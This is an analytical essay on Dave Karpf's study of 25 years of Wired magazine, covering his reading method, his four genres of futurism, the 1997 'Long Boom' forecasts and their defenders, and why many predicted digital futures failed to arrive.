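# Dave Karpf's study of Wired magazine's archive and its failed predictions

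## How Karpf read 25 years of Wired

Dave Karpf is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies futurism, the public claims that pundits, consultants, activists and novelists make about what technology and society will become. In the summer of 2018 he read all 25 years of the technology magazine Wired to see how people at the time had imagined the "digital future". Much of what they expected never happened, or happened late and in a different form. Karpf wrote about the reading for the magazine's anniversary issue that October. He has worked on the material ever since, in a newsletter called *The Future, Now and Then* and in a book due in January 2027.

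Karpf came to the Wired project from political organising. He told Hendrix (2022), in *Rescuing the Future from Silicon Valley*, that he spent about 15 years in various roles with the Sierra Club, a large American environmental organisation, and sat on its board from 2004 to 2010. He then wrote two books on online activism. *The MoveOn Effect* (2012) describes a new generation of advocacy groups that organise over the internet, and *Analytic Activism* (2016) describes how such groups use data to pick their tactics. In *What I'm looking for in the WIRED back catalog*, written as an interview with his own self-doubt, Karpf traces both books to things he had misjudged or missed. In 1999 he met the head of MoveOn and thought the group's online petitions rather silly, but by 2003 MoveOn was helping to bring out mass anti-war demonstrations. Since then he has looked for and studied the places where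 his expectations fail, and in the Wired project he does the same with other people's predictions.

Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe launched Wired in San Francisco in 1993, promising readers in the opening pages "social changes so profound their only parallel is probably the discovery of fire." Within a year, as Karpf recounts in an essay on the magazine's beginnings, they had more than 100,000 subscribers and a National Magazine Award. But they spent more than they earned, and in 1998 the publisher Condé Nast took over the magazine and the founders had to leave. Rossetto's Wired stood for techno-optimism, the view that technology and markets, left largely alone, will make life better for nearly everyone. Later editors moved away from this view, hesitantly in the mid-2010s and openly from 2017. Nick Thompson, then the new editor, told Bilton (2017) that Wired had started as a magazine for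 nerds far from power, and that the people it covered now had a lot of power.

### From a class to a book

Karpf had the idea in about 2011, when he was a new professor at Rutgers University. He wanted to design a class where students would read back issues of Wired and see what the digital future looked like in retrospect. People were still enthusiastic about Web 2.0, the period from about 2004 when blogs, social networks and other user-made sites led the internet. He suspected that looking back at earlier waves of optimism would reveal problems people were then ignoring. He set the plan aside because he thought it was too odd for someone without tenure.

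Karpf returned to the project in 2017. By then he had tenure at George Washington, and the first months of Donald Trump's presidency had made current politics exhausting to study. He reasoned that history, at least, doesn't keep changing. Early the next year he mentioned the plan to a Wired editor during a conversation about something else, and the editor pointed out that the magazine's 25th birthday was coming. His private project now had a commission from Wired and a deadline.

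Karpf did the first reading in six weeks at the university's Gelman Library, covering about seven issues a day if Wired published roughly a dozen a year. The resulting essay, *Why the Future Never Arrives*, ran in October 2018. He has since treated it as a first pass that left much unsaid. Four years later, he told Hendrix he had been most surprised that the consumer internet seemed to change much more slowly after about 2010 than before, while Wired's writers kept announcing upheavals as often as before.

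After the first reading, Karpf began teaching a class on the material. He also chose the articles that best caught the feel of the magazine, three for each year from 1993 to 2017, and published the list when he resolved to finish a second, fuller reading in 2023. Some of the articles work well in pairs, and he likes to assign the novelist William Gibson's 1999 piece on his eBay obsession with a 2011 article on the decline of the internet auction.

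The second reading took far longer to get going. Karpf spent a couple of years helping to run his school, and the pandemic and a second child followed. He started the newsletter in June 2021 to work out ideas for the book, but for a year it hardly helped. In *the future now and then then and now*, he recalls having outlines for a dozen essays and making no progress on any of them. In July 2022 he made a rule that he would write something every week, and he went on to write more than 200 posts. In his 116th post, *some personal news*, he announced that he was working with the publisher W. W. Norton. He had meant to turn the second reading into a manuscript in 2024, but he told Riley (2026) in *Back to the Futurity* that he finished the core of it in January 2026.

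Karpf's aim for the book changed over those years. He first had in mind a critique of professional futurists, the successors of Alvin Toffler, whose forecasts sold widely in the 1970s. But that trade has mostly disappeared, in his view because technology billionaires now do their own forecasting, and he joked to Riley that a book attacking it would find "maybe 17 readers." Then the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and Karpf decided he had to answer it. He began to treat the old issues as what he calls receipts, proof that Andreessen's claims are not new and have not held up before. Karpf had gone into the library in 2018 with no particular thesis, but after the manifesto he was arguing against a specific opponent, which is a reason to ask whether any example in the later work is typical of the archive or merely useful against Andreessen.

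The finished book is *Vaporware, Inc.: How Silicon Valley Sells the Future to Control the Present*. (Vaporware is the industry's word for products that companies announce and never deliver.) In his announcement, *PRE-ORDER* (2026), Karpf gives the publication date as 12 January 2027 and says he read well beyond Wired for the book, since one magazine cannot represent a whole culture. NetGalley's listing for advance readers, *Vaporware, Inc*, gives the length as 256 pages. In early December 2026 buyers can only pre-order the book, though reviewers have had copies for some weeks. In *New Flaming Hydra Essay, plus some early Vaporware reviews*, Karpf (2026) quoted three favourable reviews: Kirkus Reviews found his scepticism convincing, Publishers Weekly called the book "razor-sharp", and the technology critic Audrey Watters enjoyed the jokes. Karpf chose these quotations himself, so they are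 unlikely to include any doubts the reviewers had. Material on Wired that did not fit into the book is due to appear in the newsletter.

### The reading, step by step

Karpf describes his research design as deliberately simple, "a bit of a kludge, and very transparent." It follows advice he gave other scholars in a 2012 paper on studying the internet in "internet time", the idea that the internet changes so fast that knowledge about it soon goes out of date.

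Karpf reads every issue in chronological order and takes what he calls field notes on how the digital future looked at that moment. He periodically reviews the notes and writes about the patterns he sees. He works inductively, drawing themes from the reading instead of starting with a fixed list. He also marks each feature article on certain recurring subjects, including journalism, virtual reality, politics, dating and music. After finishing the archive, he pulls out all the articles on one subject, a set he calls a throughline, and reads them by themselves, again in chronological order.

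Tracing virtual reality through the archive shows how similar Wired's promises stayed over the years. In 1993, its writers counted virtual reality among the technologies of a revolution already under way. In 2014, the magazine ran a cover story on how the Oculus headset had finally made it real, and in 2016 it ran a long feature on Magic Leap, a secretive company with similar hopes for augmented reality. Subscribers would have read these pieces years apart, each with its own new evidence, so the similarity is easier to notice for someone who reads them in one sitting.

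For the second reading, Karpf began recording the number of pages and advertisements in each issue and the kinds of product on sale. Issues run from under 100 pages to over 400. He expects no great discovery from these figures, which measure Wired's commercial standing rather than its predictions. He wants them mainly to illustrate the magazine's changing fortunes, and has already charted pages and advertisements for the Rossetto years to contrast its growing size with its failure to make a profit.

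Karpf also insists on doing all of the reading himself, because he finds that the routine gives him time to have ideas and to judge which patterns deserve more work. He says anyone could repeat it, though few would bother, and he used to joke that his methods were "indistinguishable from dares." The drawback is that the themes depend on one person's judgment. His account of the method doesn't include a second reader to check whether the same patterns turn up in the same issues.

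### Why Karpf keeps no score

Karpf has actively avoided listing Wired's predictions and marking each one right or wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had tested predictions in a similar way for *Expert Political Judgment*, asking political experts for forecasts definite enough to check and then comparing them with what happened.

His reason is that futurism "is never actually about accurately predicting the course of events." Futurists tell a story about the past and present that leads up to a proposal for what people should do or value. Some want to promote an ideology, some want money or attention, and some want to warn people. A warning that people heed may well turn out false, and a scorer would count that success as an error. Karpf points out that Tetlock's own experts kept saying that the predictions he called wrong had been meant to do something else, and he thinks Tetlock should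 have taken that objection more seriously. Karpf got more from Daniel Drezner's *The Ideas Industry*, a study of the incentives behind what public thinkers say. But he wanted to focus on the predictions and identify their recurring blind spots, rather than write a similar book about technology.

This is a fair account of what many predictions are for, but someone still has to decide which of them came true. Karpf does this all the time, by intuition. In 2001 the Wired writer Charles Platt told readers that they wanted broadband, would get it, would pay for it and would like it. Karpf gives him three out of four, on the grounds that everyone hates their cable company, and that score is reasonable. The 1997 cover story "Push!", a manifesto about media that would replace the web browser, is harder to judge. Karpf has read it half a dozen times and lectured on it three times, and he admits he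 doesn't entirely understand it. He still counts it among Wired's biggest misses. A former editor of the magazine, replying under that essay, listed "Push!" among the stories that had "proved generally correct over time". With no agreed test of what the article predicted, neither of them can show that the other is wrong.

Karpf can show that Wired repeated certain promises and that particular ones failed, but not what share of its predictions failed or whether its writers did any worse than the sceptics of their day. He also includes predictions that held up. One is a 1993 essay by the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who feared networks that would foster addiction while giant corporations pushed mindless consumption. Another is a 1994 article on advertising, in which Karpf sees the outline of today's trade in personal data.

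Karpf calls himself a descriptivist, good at poking around and spotting what does not fit. He says the best social scientists go on to test competing explanations in a way that would persuade a doubtful colleague, but he tends to lose interest before that stage, once he has an answer that satisfies him. He does not claim to be a historian. His graduate training was in the branch of political science closest to history, where scholars use old press coverage to learn what people were saying at the time, though usually about the nineteenth century. When he first read the archive, he knew little of the scholarship on technology beyond one book by Fred Turner and one by Bruno Latour. He has since read about 120 more, but doubts that he knows the field as well as people trained in it. He has also largely given up on peer-reviewed journals, which he finds too slow for his kind of work, so he has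 published most of these ideas in his newsletter, where readers can object but no referee has to approve them first.

### The periods of the magazine

Karpf divides the archive into periods based on how well the industry was doing. He set the dates himself, and they are approximate. The boom and crash periods overlap in 2000.

| Period | Years | What Karpf finds in Wired |
|---|---|---|
| Before the web | 1993–94 | The "digital revolution" means interactive television, virtual reality and bulletin boards. The first feature on the World Wide Web comes at the end of 1994. |
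| Dotcom boom | 1995–2000 | Internet shares soar. At first everything seems possible and possibly a mirage; by 1999 the writers expect the good times to last. |
| Crash | 2000–02 | Share prices collapse, and the staff need a while to shake off their denial. The magazine does not find its stride again until 2004. |
| Web 2.0 | 2004–09 | Big-picture essays such as "The Long Tail", and early profiles of Wikipedia, MySpace, YouTube and Facebook. |
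| Slower years | from 2010 | Tablets, 3D printing, wearable devices and virtual reality each get their turn as the next big thing, and the verdict on each takes longer to come in. |
| Critical turn | from 2017 | The "techlash", a public backlash against the large technology companies. |

Three years after publishing that scheme, Karpf also divided Wired's history by editor. His *If you still don't understand why Wired covers politics* reviewed all seven editors-in-chief in March 2026, when investors were talking of buying the magazine and restoring its old optimism. Rossetto's years were openly ideological. Katrina Heron (1998–2001) published issues of 300 to 400 pages, half of them advertisements, with less ideology and even more confidence. Chris Anderson (2001–12) brought back a milder optimism. Under Scott Dadich (2013–16), the magazine tried to take politics seriously but, Karpf thinks,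 mostly failed, though two of the articles he teaches come from that time. Thompson's reporters (2017–20) confronted the big platforms, and Gideon Lichfield's (2021–23) covered the cryptocurrency bubble critically but, in hindsight, too respectfully. Karpf thinks the current editor, Katie Drummond, has made the best Wired of all by breaking news about people in power. Drummond often hears complaints that Wired has strayed from its roots, according to a New York Times profile summarised in Roush (2026), *How Drummond has remade Wired*.

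The two schemes suggest different causes for the change in tone, and Karpf checked which fitted better in one case. He compared the staff list in Rossetto's last issue as editor with the list a year later. About 90 per cent of the editorial, writing and creative team had stayed, and the magazine of 1998 and 1999 read much like that of 1995 or 1996, though the product reviews no longer included helicopters and submarines, and libertarian futurists got somewhat less space. Karpf concludes that Wired changed over the decades mostly in response to the industry, as the companies its writers had once hailed as the future became part of the establishment.

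## How Wired's futurists made their claims

Some futurists agree with Karpf that their work is more about influence than accuracy. Joseph Coates, a veteran futurist, told a World Future Society conference that being useful mattered more than being right. Gizmodo's *The Point Of Futurism Isn't To Make Accurate Predictions* quotes him as saying, "The ultimate purpose is to change people's minds." On this view, how much a failed prediction matters depends on what it was meant to do.

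### Four kinds of futurism

In a January 2024 newsletter essay, *What we talk about when we talk about The Future*, Karpf sorted futurists into four genres. He wanted to separate idle talk from predictions that matter, which he calls "load-bearing futures." He offers no formal test for telling the two apart, but he says how far he would trust each genre.

Pundits make the most predictions and have the least to lose if they are wrong. Karpf compares them to a panel of sports commentators before a big game. Nobody knows who will win, but saying so would make a dull programme, so the panel offers lively guesses. Pundits are mainly talking about the present, and they bring in the future to make it seem more important. Karpf would give such predictions little weight but not dismiss them, because a quick guess can help people think about where things are heading. He is more critical of election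 pundits, whose talk of who is ahead displaces substantive discussion.

Professional futurists work slowly and take the future as their whole subject. Many are consultants who lead executives through scenario planning, in which a group writes detailed stories of possible futures. Karpf accepts that the method doesn't require optimism, but the version Wired made popular was techno-optimist throughout. He complains that consultants have good reason to tell wealthy clients what they want to hear, and that their exercises often let people feel consulted without giving them a say in decisions about money. He also thinks the optimism hides a political programme. If entrepreneurs, engineers and investors drive all progress, then citizens and regulators help most by staying out of the way. He would check these futurists' record more closely than the pundits'.

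Karpf names his third genre after Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Cassandras describe a bad future so that people will act to prevent it, whereas doomers just say that the end is near. Karpf knows the style from his years in the environmental movement, and he says it was almost entirely absent from early Wired. One exception is Mitch Kapor's 1993 warning about addictive networks. Karpf thinks Cassandras believe more firmly than any other futurists that people can change what happens.

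His two examples are the ozone hole and Y2K. Scientists warned that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. Y2K arose because programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years fixing them. In both cases the disaster never came, and the people who had warned of it got little credit.

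A warning that prevented a disaster looks the same afterwards as a false alarm. The case for the ozone warning is stronger than the case for Y2K, because scientists measured the damage to the ozone layer and later the start of its recovery. Engineers fixed real Y2K faults, but some countries that had spent far less, such as Italy, also got through 1 January 2000 with few failures. Karpf admits that a Cassandra can sound exactly like someone whipping up a moral panic, so he would take a warning seriously enough to check the evidence for both the problem and the proposed remedy. He considers warnings that pass this check the most valuable kind of futurism.

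Karpf thinks science fiction writers take the future more seriously than anyone else because they have to build a world that feels real. But they don't have to propose policies or stay within present limits. Ray Bradbury told Wired in October 1998 that with *Fahrenheit 451* he had been "trying to prevent a future, not predict one." The novelist Charlie Stross complains that technology billionaires treat the dystopias of the 1980s as plans, and he advises people to be wary of ideas from science fiction writers. Karpf would pay attention to those ideas, as long as readers remember that they come from artists who can't foretell the future.

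One reader replied to Karpf that utopians and dystopians both make assumptions, just in opposite directions, and asked where the realists were. This is a fair criticism of the labels, since a gloomy forecast deserves no more trust than a cheerful one. But Karpf's demand for evidence would work just as well on the optimists, and he could apply it without first labeling anyone a utopian or dystopian.

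### Wired's money and its investors

Wired's owners had commercial reasons to favour confident predictions. The magazine sold a lot of advertising under Rossetto, but he spent the income on other ventures, including the HotWired website, a search engine, a book publisher and a television unit. HotWired sold the first banner advertisements on the web, at $10,000 a month with a three-month minimum. Karpf says it was still a decade or two ahead of its time, too early to survive as a business.

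In 1996 Rossetto tried twice to sell shares in the company to the public and failed both times. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin wrote that its prospectus "sounds like a cry for help." Michael Wolff, a writer who had advised Rossetto on publishing, wrote in his book *Burn Rate* that investors might value a loss-making software company with a good brand at twenty times its revenue, but a loss-making publisher at one times revenue at best. To get the higher price, Wolff argued, Rossetto had to persuade investors that his staff had a feeling for the future that other people lacked.

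Karpf notices that Wired's predictions became wilder in 1996 and 1997, the years of "Push!" and "The Long Boom". He wonders whether Rossetto was trying to regain control of a failing company or whether the whole technology business was getting louder, but doesn't decide. The magazine's later history weakens the financial explanation, because by Karpf's comparison Wired read much the same for two years after Condé Nast took over in 1998. Another writer from the period replied to him that the mainstream press and broadcasters had shared Wired's outlook, and that critical articles were much harder to get published. The failed share offerings may have sharpened the tone of 1997, but many people with no shares to sell were just as optimistic.

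Some of the futurists Wired promoted had a financial stake in the magazine. In 1994 it ran "Conspiracy of Heretics", Joel Garreau's profile of the Global Business Network, a scenario-planning consultancy. According to the subheading, the network was founded "to shape the future of the world" and was succeeding. Garreau didn't mention that the network was an investor in Wired, an omission Karpf credits Fred Turner with pointing out. Nicholas Negroponte, head of the MIT Media Lab, had also bought a tenth of the business for $75,000, in a deal that included the back-page column. Wired also never told its readers about its failed share offerings, which outside observers considered a turning point for the internet business. Readers needed to know about the network's investment to judge Garreau's profile, though none of this makes a prediction false.

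### The Long Boom

Peter Schwartz, the chairman of the Global Business Network, and Peter Leyden, an editor at Wired, wrote "The Long Boom," the magazine's cover story in July 1997. On the cover, Wired promised "25 years of prosperity, freedom, and a better environment for the whole world" and asked readers whether they had a problem with that.

According to Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish 'Scary Accurate' Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?*, Schwartz and Leyden based their argument on two trends, that technology was advancing faster and faster and that countries were opening up to one another. They expected computers and telecommunications, then biotechnology, nanotechnology and clean energy, to raise productivity. Governments would deregulate, privatise, welcome foreign investment and cut their deficits. The resulting growth would increase government revenue and make people more generous.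 The rich would also have a selfish reason to include the poor, because a network is worth more to everyone when more people join it.

The magazine also printed a four-page fold-out timeline from 1980 to 2020. It showed technology and globalisation at the bottom, driving the economy, politics and finally "civilization". In *What hath Wired wrought?*, a post to the nettime mailing list, valis (1998) called the timeline the most cogent part of the article but complained that the authors said little that was concrete about how the economy worked. By then Wired was selling colour reprints for $5 each.

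Karpf and others have since gone back to the forecasts. *The end of the Long Boom* (Dunn, 2022), published in the New Statesman for the article's 25th anniversary, compared the article with what happened. The table combines forecasts picked out by Dunn, by valis, and by Karpf in *The Curse of the Long Boom*.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Videophones catch on around 2005 | Dunn counts this as a hit, since the first iPhone came out in 2007. |
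| Intel builds a chip with a billion transistors around 2010 | Intel managed it in 2005, according to Dunn. |
| Tax revenue ends the US deficit by about 2000 | The budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001, then went back into deficit. |
| Russia has a solid economy by about 2005 | The economy grew, but under a kleptocracy. |
| Britain joins the euro in the early 2000s | Britain kept the pound and left the European Union in 2020. |
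| Electric cars end the age of oil in 2008 | The price of oil reached a record that year. |
| Growth makes China democratic | China grew very fast and remained a one-party state. |
| The world economy doubles every decade or so after about 2005 | It has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year, a rate that takes about 23 years to double it. |
| People land on Mars by 2020 | Nobody did. |

Schwartz and Leyden were better at predicting computers than politics, though their predictions about Mars and the electric car were badly wrong too. The growth forecast matters most, because so much else in the article depended on it. Doubling in a decade takes growth of about 7 per cent a year. By 1999, when they turned the article into a book with the entrepreneur Joel Hyatt, they had lowered this to between 4 and 6 per cent, but even 4 per cent was too high.

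The article is best remembered for a half-page list of ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short. The list spread on Twitter in 2021, and Snopes confirmed it was genuine. Schwartz and Leyden listed a new cold war between America and China, new technologies that fail to raise productivity, a Russian kleptocracy, a halt to European integration, an ecological crisis, a wave of crime and terrorism, a rise in cancer caused by pollution, soaring energy prices, a plague, and a social and cultural backlash.

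Karpf says that basically all of the spoilers happened. Fewer did if they are judged by what Schwartz and Leyden wrote. Their plague kills about 200 million people, many times the toll of Covid-19. Their ecological crisis brings famine, and the cancer epidemic never came. American productivity grew quickly until about 2004, then slowed. A professional futurist, writing about Karpf's essay in a post republished by The Good Men Project, estimated that about half of the spoilers happened, perhaps more, which seems closer to the truth.

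Karpf's better point is that the authors listed dangers without estimating how likely they were or discussing how to avoid them. He compares the article to an 11,000-word description of a picnic that mentions in passing that it might rain.

### Leyden's defence and Karpf's objections

Leyden returned to the article in a 2022 essay, "The Great Progression", and concluded that its main story had "pretty much played out by 2020". Internet users had grown from 25 million to 4 billion. China's economy had grown from less than $1 trillion in 1995 to $15 trillion, and 800 million people there had left extreme poverty. The Dow Jones index of American shares had risen from 5,000 in 1995 to 30,000. He admitted that he and Schwartz had expected a landing on Mars and more progress on climate change. He wrote that all ten spoilers had appeared in some form but "did not stop the overarching story."

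Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022) reports that Schwartz still believes in the long boom, though he expects more wars, panics and pandemics, and that he considers fear of the future one of today's worst problems.

The figures on China and the internet are impressive, and many people in 1997 would have called them far-fetched. A critic who mentions only Russia and Mars leaves out one of the largest falls in poverty in history. The share prices are weaker evidence. Leyden counts from 1995, but the Dow had already reached about 8,000 in the month the article appeared. Dunn attributes the long rise in shares after 2009 mainly to central banks, which created more than $10 trillion in new money. Dunn also notes that productivity growth in Britain fell over the same period and real wages stagnated.

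Leyden's defence also depends on what the main story was. *Writing on The Great Progression & Much More*, on the website of his company, Reinvent, describes it as the spread of the digital revolution and globalisation, and on that description he was mostly right. But the cover promised prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world. Of these, only prosperity spread widely, though more slowly than forecast. Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties in every country, recorded a net decline each year from 2006 to 2020, and Leyden concedes the point about the climate.

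The former Wired editor who replied to Karpf makes a similar defence of the whole magazine. He says its writers were less interested in being optimistic than in heralding a technology that would transform politics, the economy and culture, and that nobody claimed to know exactly where it would lead. He cringed a little at "Push!" and "The Long Boom" when they came out, and was sometimes surprised to see them hold up. "Tech DID change everything!" he writes. Wired did see the importance of the internet early, and Karpf doesn't dispute that. But the magazine also promised 25 years of prosperity on a cover, which is a claim to know where things are going, and the statement that technology changes everything would be just as true if the changes had been terrible. The editor adds that worrying achieves little except perhaps to delay change somewhat, but worry about the ozone layer led governments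 to phase out the chemicals that were damaging it.

Karpf's first objection is that a scenario of this kind is "just a prediction clad in fake mustache and jaunty hat." Schwartz and Leyden called the long boom "one possible future", which lets an author take credit if it arrives and avoid blame if it doesn't. *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom*, Knowledge at Wharton's friendly review of the 1999 book, shows the ambiguity. The reviewer praises the authors for not waffling about growth of 4 to 6 per cent, but a few paragraphs later says this is not a book of predictions.

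Working futurists defend the use of scenarios, but not Schwartz and Leyden's. The writer republished by The Good Men Project says scenarios should come in sets of three or four, so that clients can prepare for different futures. In a proper set, some of the ten spoilers would have shaped the other scenarios. By publishing only the best case, Schwartz and Leyden turned it into a forecast. Consultants still write scenarios in sets, and BCG's *Beyond Tomorrow* (2026) offers business leaders four versions of 2050.

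In reply to Karpf, a reader who works in organisational strategy distinguished forecasting, which predicts where things are going, from backcasting, which starts from where people want to be and works out how to get there. "The Long Boom" makes more sense as backcasting. Schwartz and Leyden, who wrote it, said they wanted to spread "a radically optimistic meme" because a positive story can inspire people through hard times, and by that standard a missed date hardly matters. But a backcast is useful for the steps it sets out, and people who want to reach a goal need to know what might stop them. Schwartz and Leyden gave those obstacles half a page. Karpf's objection therefore applies to the article as Wired published it, but not to scenario planning in general.

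Karpf's second objection is that people who reinterpret their predictions until they come out right will never learn anything. He adds this to a rule from the writer Dan Davies, that people who make no predictions will never know what to be surprised by. The objection is a little unfair to Leyden, who named two misses without prompting. By counting his hits and misses, Leyden also treated the article as a prediction and gave up some of the deniability that Karpf complains about. But he didn't ask why the politics had gone so wrong, and judging by the sequel, he learned little from it.

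In "The Great Progression", Leyden forecasts a "Long Boom Squared" from 2025 to 2050, driven by new energy, biotechnology and information technology. He includes ten new spoilers, among them the failure of liberal democracies and a hot war with China. Karpf finds the technology plausible, as he did in the original, but thinks the essay goes wrong in predicting how people will behave. Leyden wrote that American politics had tipped towards progressivism and that the era of Reagan and Trump had ended in 2020. He called this the most "dispassionate and realistic analysis" available. He has since taken the same approach to generative AI.

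Trump won the presidency again in 2024. Leyden began publishing the expanded story as a series of essays the following spring, according to *The Great Progression*, the web page for his book project. In an interview with Socrates (2026) on the Singularity Weblog, also titled *The Great Progression*, he described Trump as a "wrecking ball" who clears away the old order and takes the political blame, so that the next coalition can build the new one. That may turn out to be true, but Leyden first counted Trump's defeat as a sign that the new era was coming and now gives his return a useful part in it, so neither result could have counted against his prediction.

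## Why the predicted futures did not arrive

Schwartz and Leyden were better at predicting technology than human behavior, and Karpf finds the same weakness throughout the archive. In essays written over several years, he gives four main explanations: Wired's writers assumed early users were typical, misjudged what people would pay for, left politics out of their economic thinking, and expected change to continue at the same pace.

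### Early users and everyone else

In 1997 the journalist Jon Katz wrote two long articles for Wired about people who were online. "Birth of a Digital Nation" described young, educated people who loved free speech and open argument and had little regard for either political party. Katz hoped they would build a more rational politics. "The Digital Citizen", published later that year, drew on a national poll that Wired had run with the investment bank Merrill Lynch. In the poll, the heaviest users of email, mobile phones and computers, who made up fewer than one in ten Americans, knew more about politics than other people and had more faith in democracy.

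Karpf objects that Katz treated the first people to arrive as a preview of everyone who would follow. Heavy users in 1997 had more money and education than the average American, and such people usually know more about politics whether or not they own a modem. More than nine in ten American adults now use the internet, and they have brought their existing opinions and quarrels with them. Growth also attracts regulators, once a network can do real harm, and investors, who will change whatever the first users liked to get a return. After rereading the issue of January 2000, Karpf concluded that the trajectory of any new technology bends towards money. Butler (2023), in *Periodical — 11*, replied that this is to be expected under capitalism.

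In a 1994 Wired article on advertising that Karpf admires, Michael Schrage and his co-authors correctly predicted that "the economics of advertising, promotion, and sponsorship" would do more than engineering to shape the new networks. They also expected phone and cable companies to charge advertisers for identifying interested households, but that business went mostly to Google and Facebook. Both passages are in Elon University's database of early internet predictions.

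### What people would pay for

Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, predicted in a 1993 Wired article, "Mediasaurus", that the mass media would be gone within ten years, "Vanished, without a trace." Slate's *Who You Calling Mediasaurus?* quotes him suggesting the New York Times and the commercial television networks as the next great institutions to become obsolete. Crichton thought people were tired of sloppy news and would pay for something better. In an extract at Elon University, he imagines a service whose facts are all true and whose statistics come from someone who understands statistics, and says it would be worth "a lot".

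The Times outlived Crichton's deadline, but by 2008 his forecast looked better because newspapers were losing staff, readers and revenue. Gunawardene (2008), in *Michael Crichton (1942-2008)*, records that Slate's Jack Shafer changed his mind and wrote that he had to "declare advantage Crichton". Techdirt's *A Look Back At Michael Crichton's Mediasaurus Prediction* (2008) also found the analysis prescient and the timing a little off. Karpf still counts the article as a failed prediction, and he is most interested in how it failed. Crichton was convinced that people would demand complete and accurate information, find it on the internet and pay for it.

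Karpf is right that newspapers declined mainly because advertisers moved to websites and readers found they could get news for free. Neither group left to find better statistics. But the New York Times, one of the companies Crichton expected to go extinct, now has more than 12 million subscribers, most of them digital, so many people will pay for careful reporting online, as well as for crosswords.

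"You've Got Smell!", the cover story of November 1999, is a clearer failure. Charles Platt profiled DigiScents, a company that planned to encode smells digitally and sell a device to release them beside the user's computer. Karpf calls it probably Wired's most famous wrong prediction, and he is struck by how seriously the magazine took the idea. DigiScents closed in 2001. That same year Platt made his mostly correct forecast about broadband, which seems to have fared better because people were already complaining about slow connections, while hardly anyone had complained about the lack of smells online.

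### Who gets the gains

According to Karpf, whose main example is "The Long Boom," the techno-optimists of 1997 expected technology to create so much wealth that everyone would prosper. They tended to oppose higher taxes on the rich because they thought these would hurt venture capitalists and slow innovation, but mostly they encouraged readers to forget about tax and look forward to nanotechnology. Karpf thinks this optimism distracted people while a handful of monopolists took the gains.

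Karpf recommends Wired's 2012 profile of Uber as a reminder of what people first imagined the company would become, when it was a young limousine service and the "sharing economy" looked promising. A programmer replying to *Silicon Valley is the Church of Moore's Law* (Karpf, 2023) argued that cheaper computing had only given Uber a way into the taxi trade, and that the expected profits depended on driving out competitors and then raising fares. Governments decide whether a company may do that, so forecasters could not have determined who would benefit by looking only at the technology.

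Karpf overstates the outcome when he writes in the same essay that wealth inequality is the only thing that has grown exponentially. Another reader looked up the figures and found that the richest 1 per cent of American households held 28.3 per cent of net worth in 1998 and 32 per cent in 2022, a modest rise. Someone pointed out in a further reply that $10 million to $15 million is enough to get into the top 1 per cent, so the group's share is a poor measure of the wealth of the billionaires Karpf has in mind. His explanation needs only the weaker claim that gains don't spread by themselves. Even the fall in Chinese poverty that Leyden cites fits this claim, since the government's decisions on land, trade and industry had a lot to do with it.

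### The slowdown of internet time

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, and for decades it did so roughly every two years. Karpf argues that people in Silicon Valley came to expect the same acceleration from society as a whole. He used to believe this too. As a graduate student in the 2000s, he saw the internet change so fast that researchers could barely keep up. Reading Wired in 2018 changed his mind, because the internet had changed little since 2013, though it had changed greatly between 1993 and 1998.

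Much of Karpf's evidence comes from consumer electronics. In the 1990s, Wired's product pages featured $6,000 laptops and $8,000 flat-screen televisions, and readers who couldn't afford them only had to wait a couple of years for something better at half the price. The computer Karpf took to campus in 1997 could barely run the version of Windows that came out in 2001. But a laptop he bought in 2012 worked well until its "e" key failed in 2021, and in 2024 Apple advertised a new iPad mainly as thinner than the last one. Karpf places the slowdown in the early 2010s but admits he hasn't pinned down the date.

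Wired kept announcing revolutions. In 2010 Steven Levy and 13 other contributors speculated about how tablets would change everything. Tablets sold very well, but Karpf thinks that for many owners the iPad is just an iPod with a larger screen. In a January 2014 cover story, Bill Wasik promised that wearable technology would be as big as the smartphone, and it still isn't. Wired put virtual reality on its cover later that year. Karpf wrote that by early 2023, people had been predicting for almost nine years that the metaverse (a shared virtual world that people would enter through headsets) was about five years away.

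Three disappointing products don't prove that change in general slowed down. One reader fairly complained that Karpf gives no working definition of the rate of innovation. He does compare forty-year periods and finds no acceleration. The personal computer, the web and the smartphone arrived between 1980 and 2020, but the car, the radio and the first commercial airlines had arrived between 1900 and 1940. Someone else could choose different inventions for these lists. The 2010s may also have felt slow to Karpf because he already had the gadgets. The share of American adults who owned a smartphone rose from about a third in 2011 to about three quarters in 2018, and a good deal changed for those who bought their first one in those years.

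The slowdown thesis works better for companies. Most of the firms that dominated the internet in 2013 still did in 2023, whereas AOL and Yahoo, which were giants in the late 1990s, had faded within a decade. This matters for regulation because technologists in the 1990s told Congress that the internet was changing too fast for anyone in government to understand it. Karpf grants that they had a point, though a self-serving one. Their argument is weaker if the same few companies offer much the same services for ten years. But a reader told Karpf in 2023 that the early days of generative AI were an odd time to announce a slowdown.

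### Wrong, or only early

Karpf concedes that it may be too soon to call any of the decade's disappointments permanent. His 2023 list included self-driving cars, 3D printing, cryptocurrency and Google's computerised glasses, but Waymo now sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities. Anyone who promised such cars for 2015 was wrong about the date, an error that matters much more to an investor than to a town planner.

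One way to tell an early forecast from a wrong one is to ask whether the predicted change eventually happened as the forecaster described. Throughout the 1990s, Wired's writers predicted that the internet would destroy television. By 2013 the magazine had a cover story on the "Platinum Age of TV", and in Karpf's view the internet had made television better. Wired also asked experts and celebrities for predictions for its January 2000 issue, and Karpf found some of them prescient. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft predicted more carefully that in three decades there would be no television as such, only video delivered over the internet. In 2025 Americans began to spend more time on streaming than on broadcast and cable combined, so Myhrvold has a good chance of being right by 2030. It would be harder to say when Bruce Sterling's forecast in the same issue had come true, shrewd as it sounds, because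 he predicted that science would become indistinguishable from product development.

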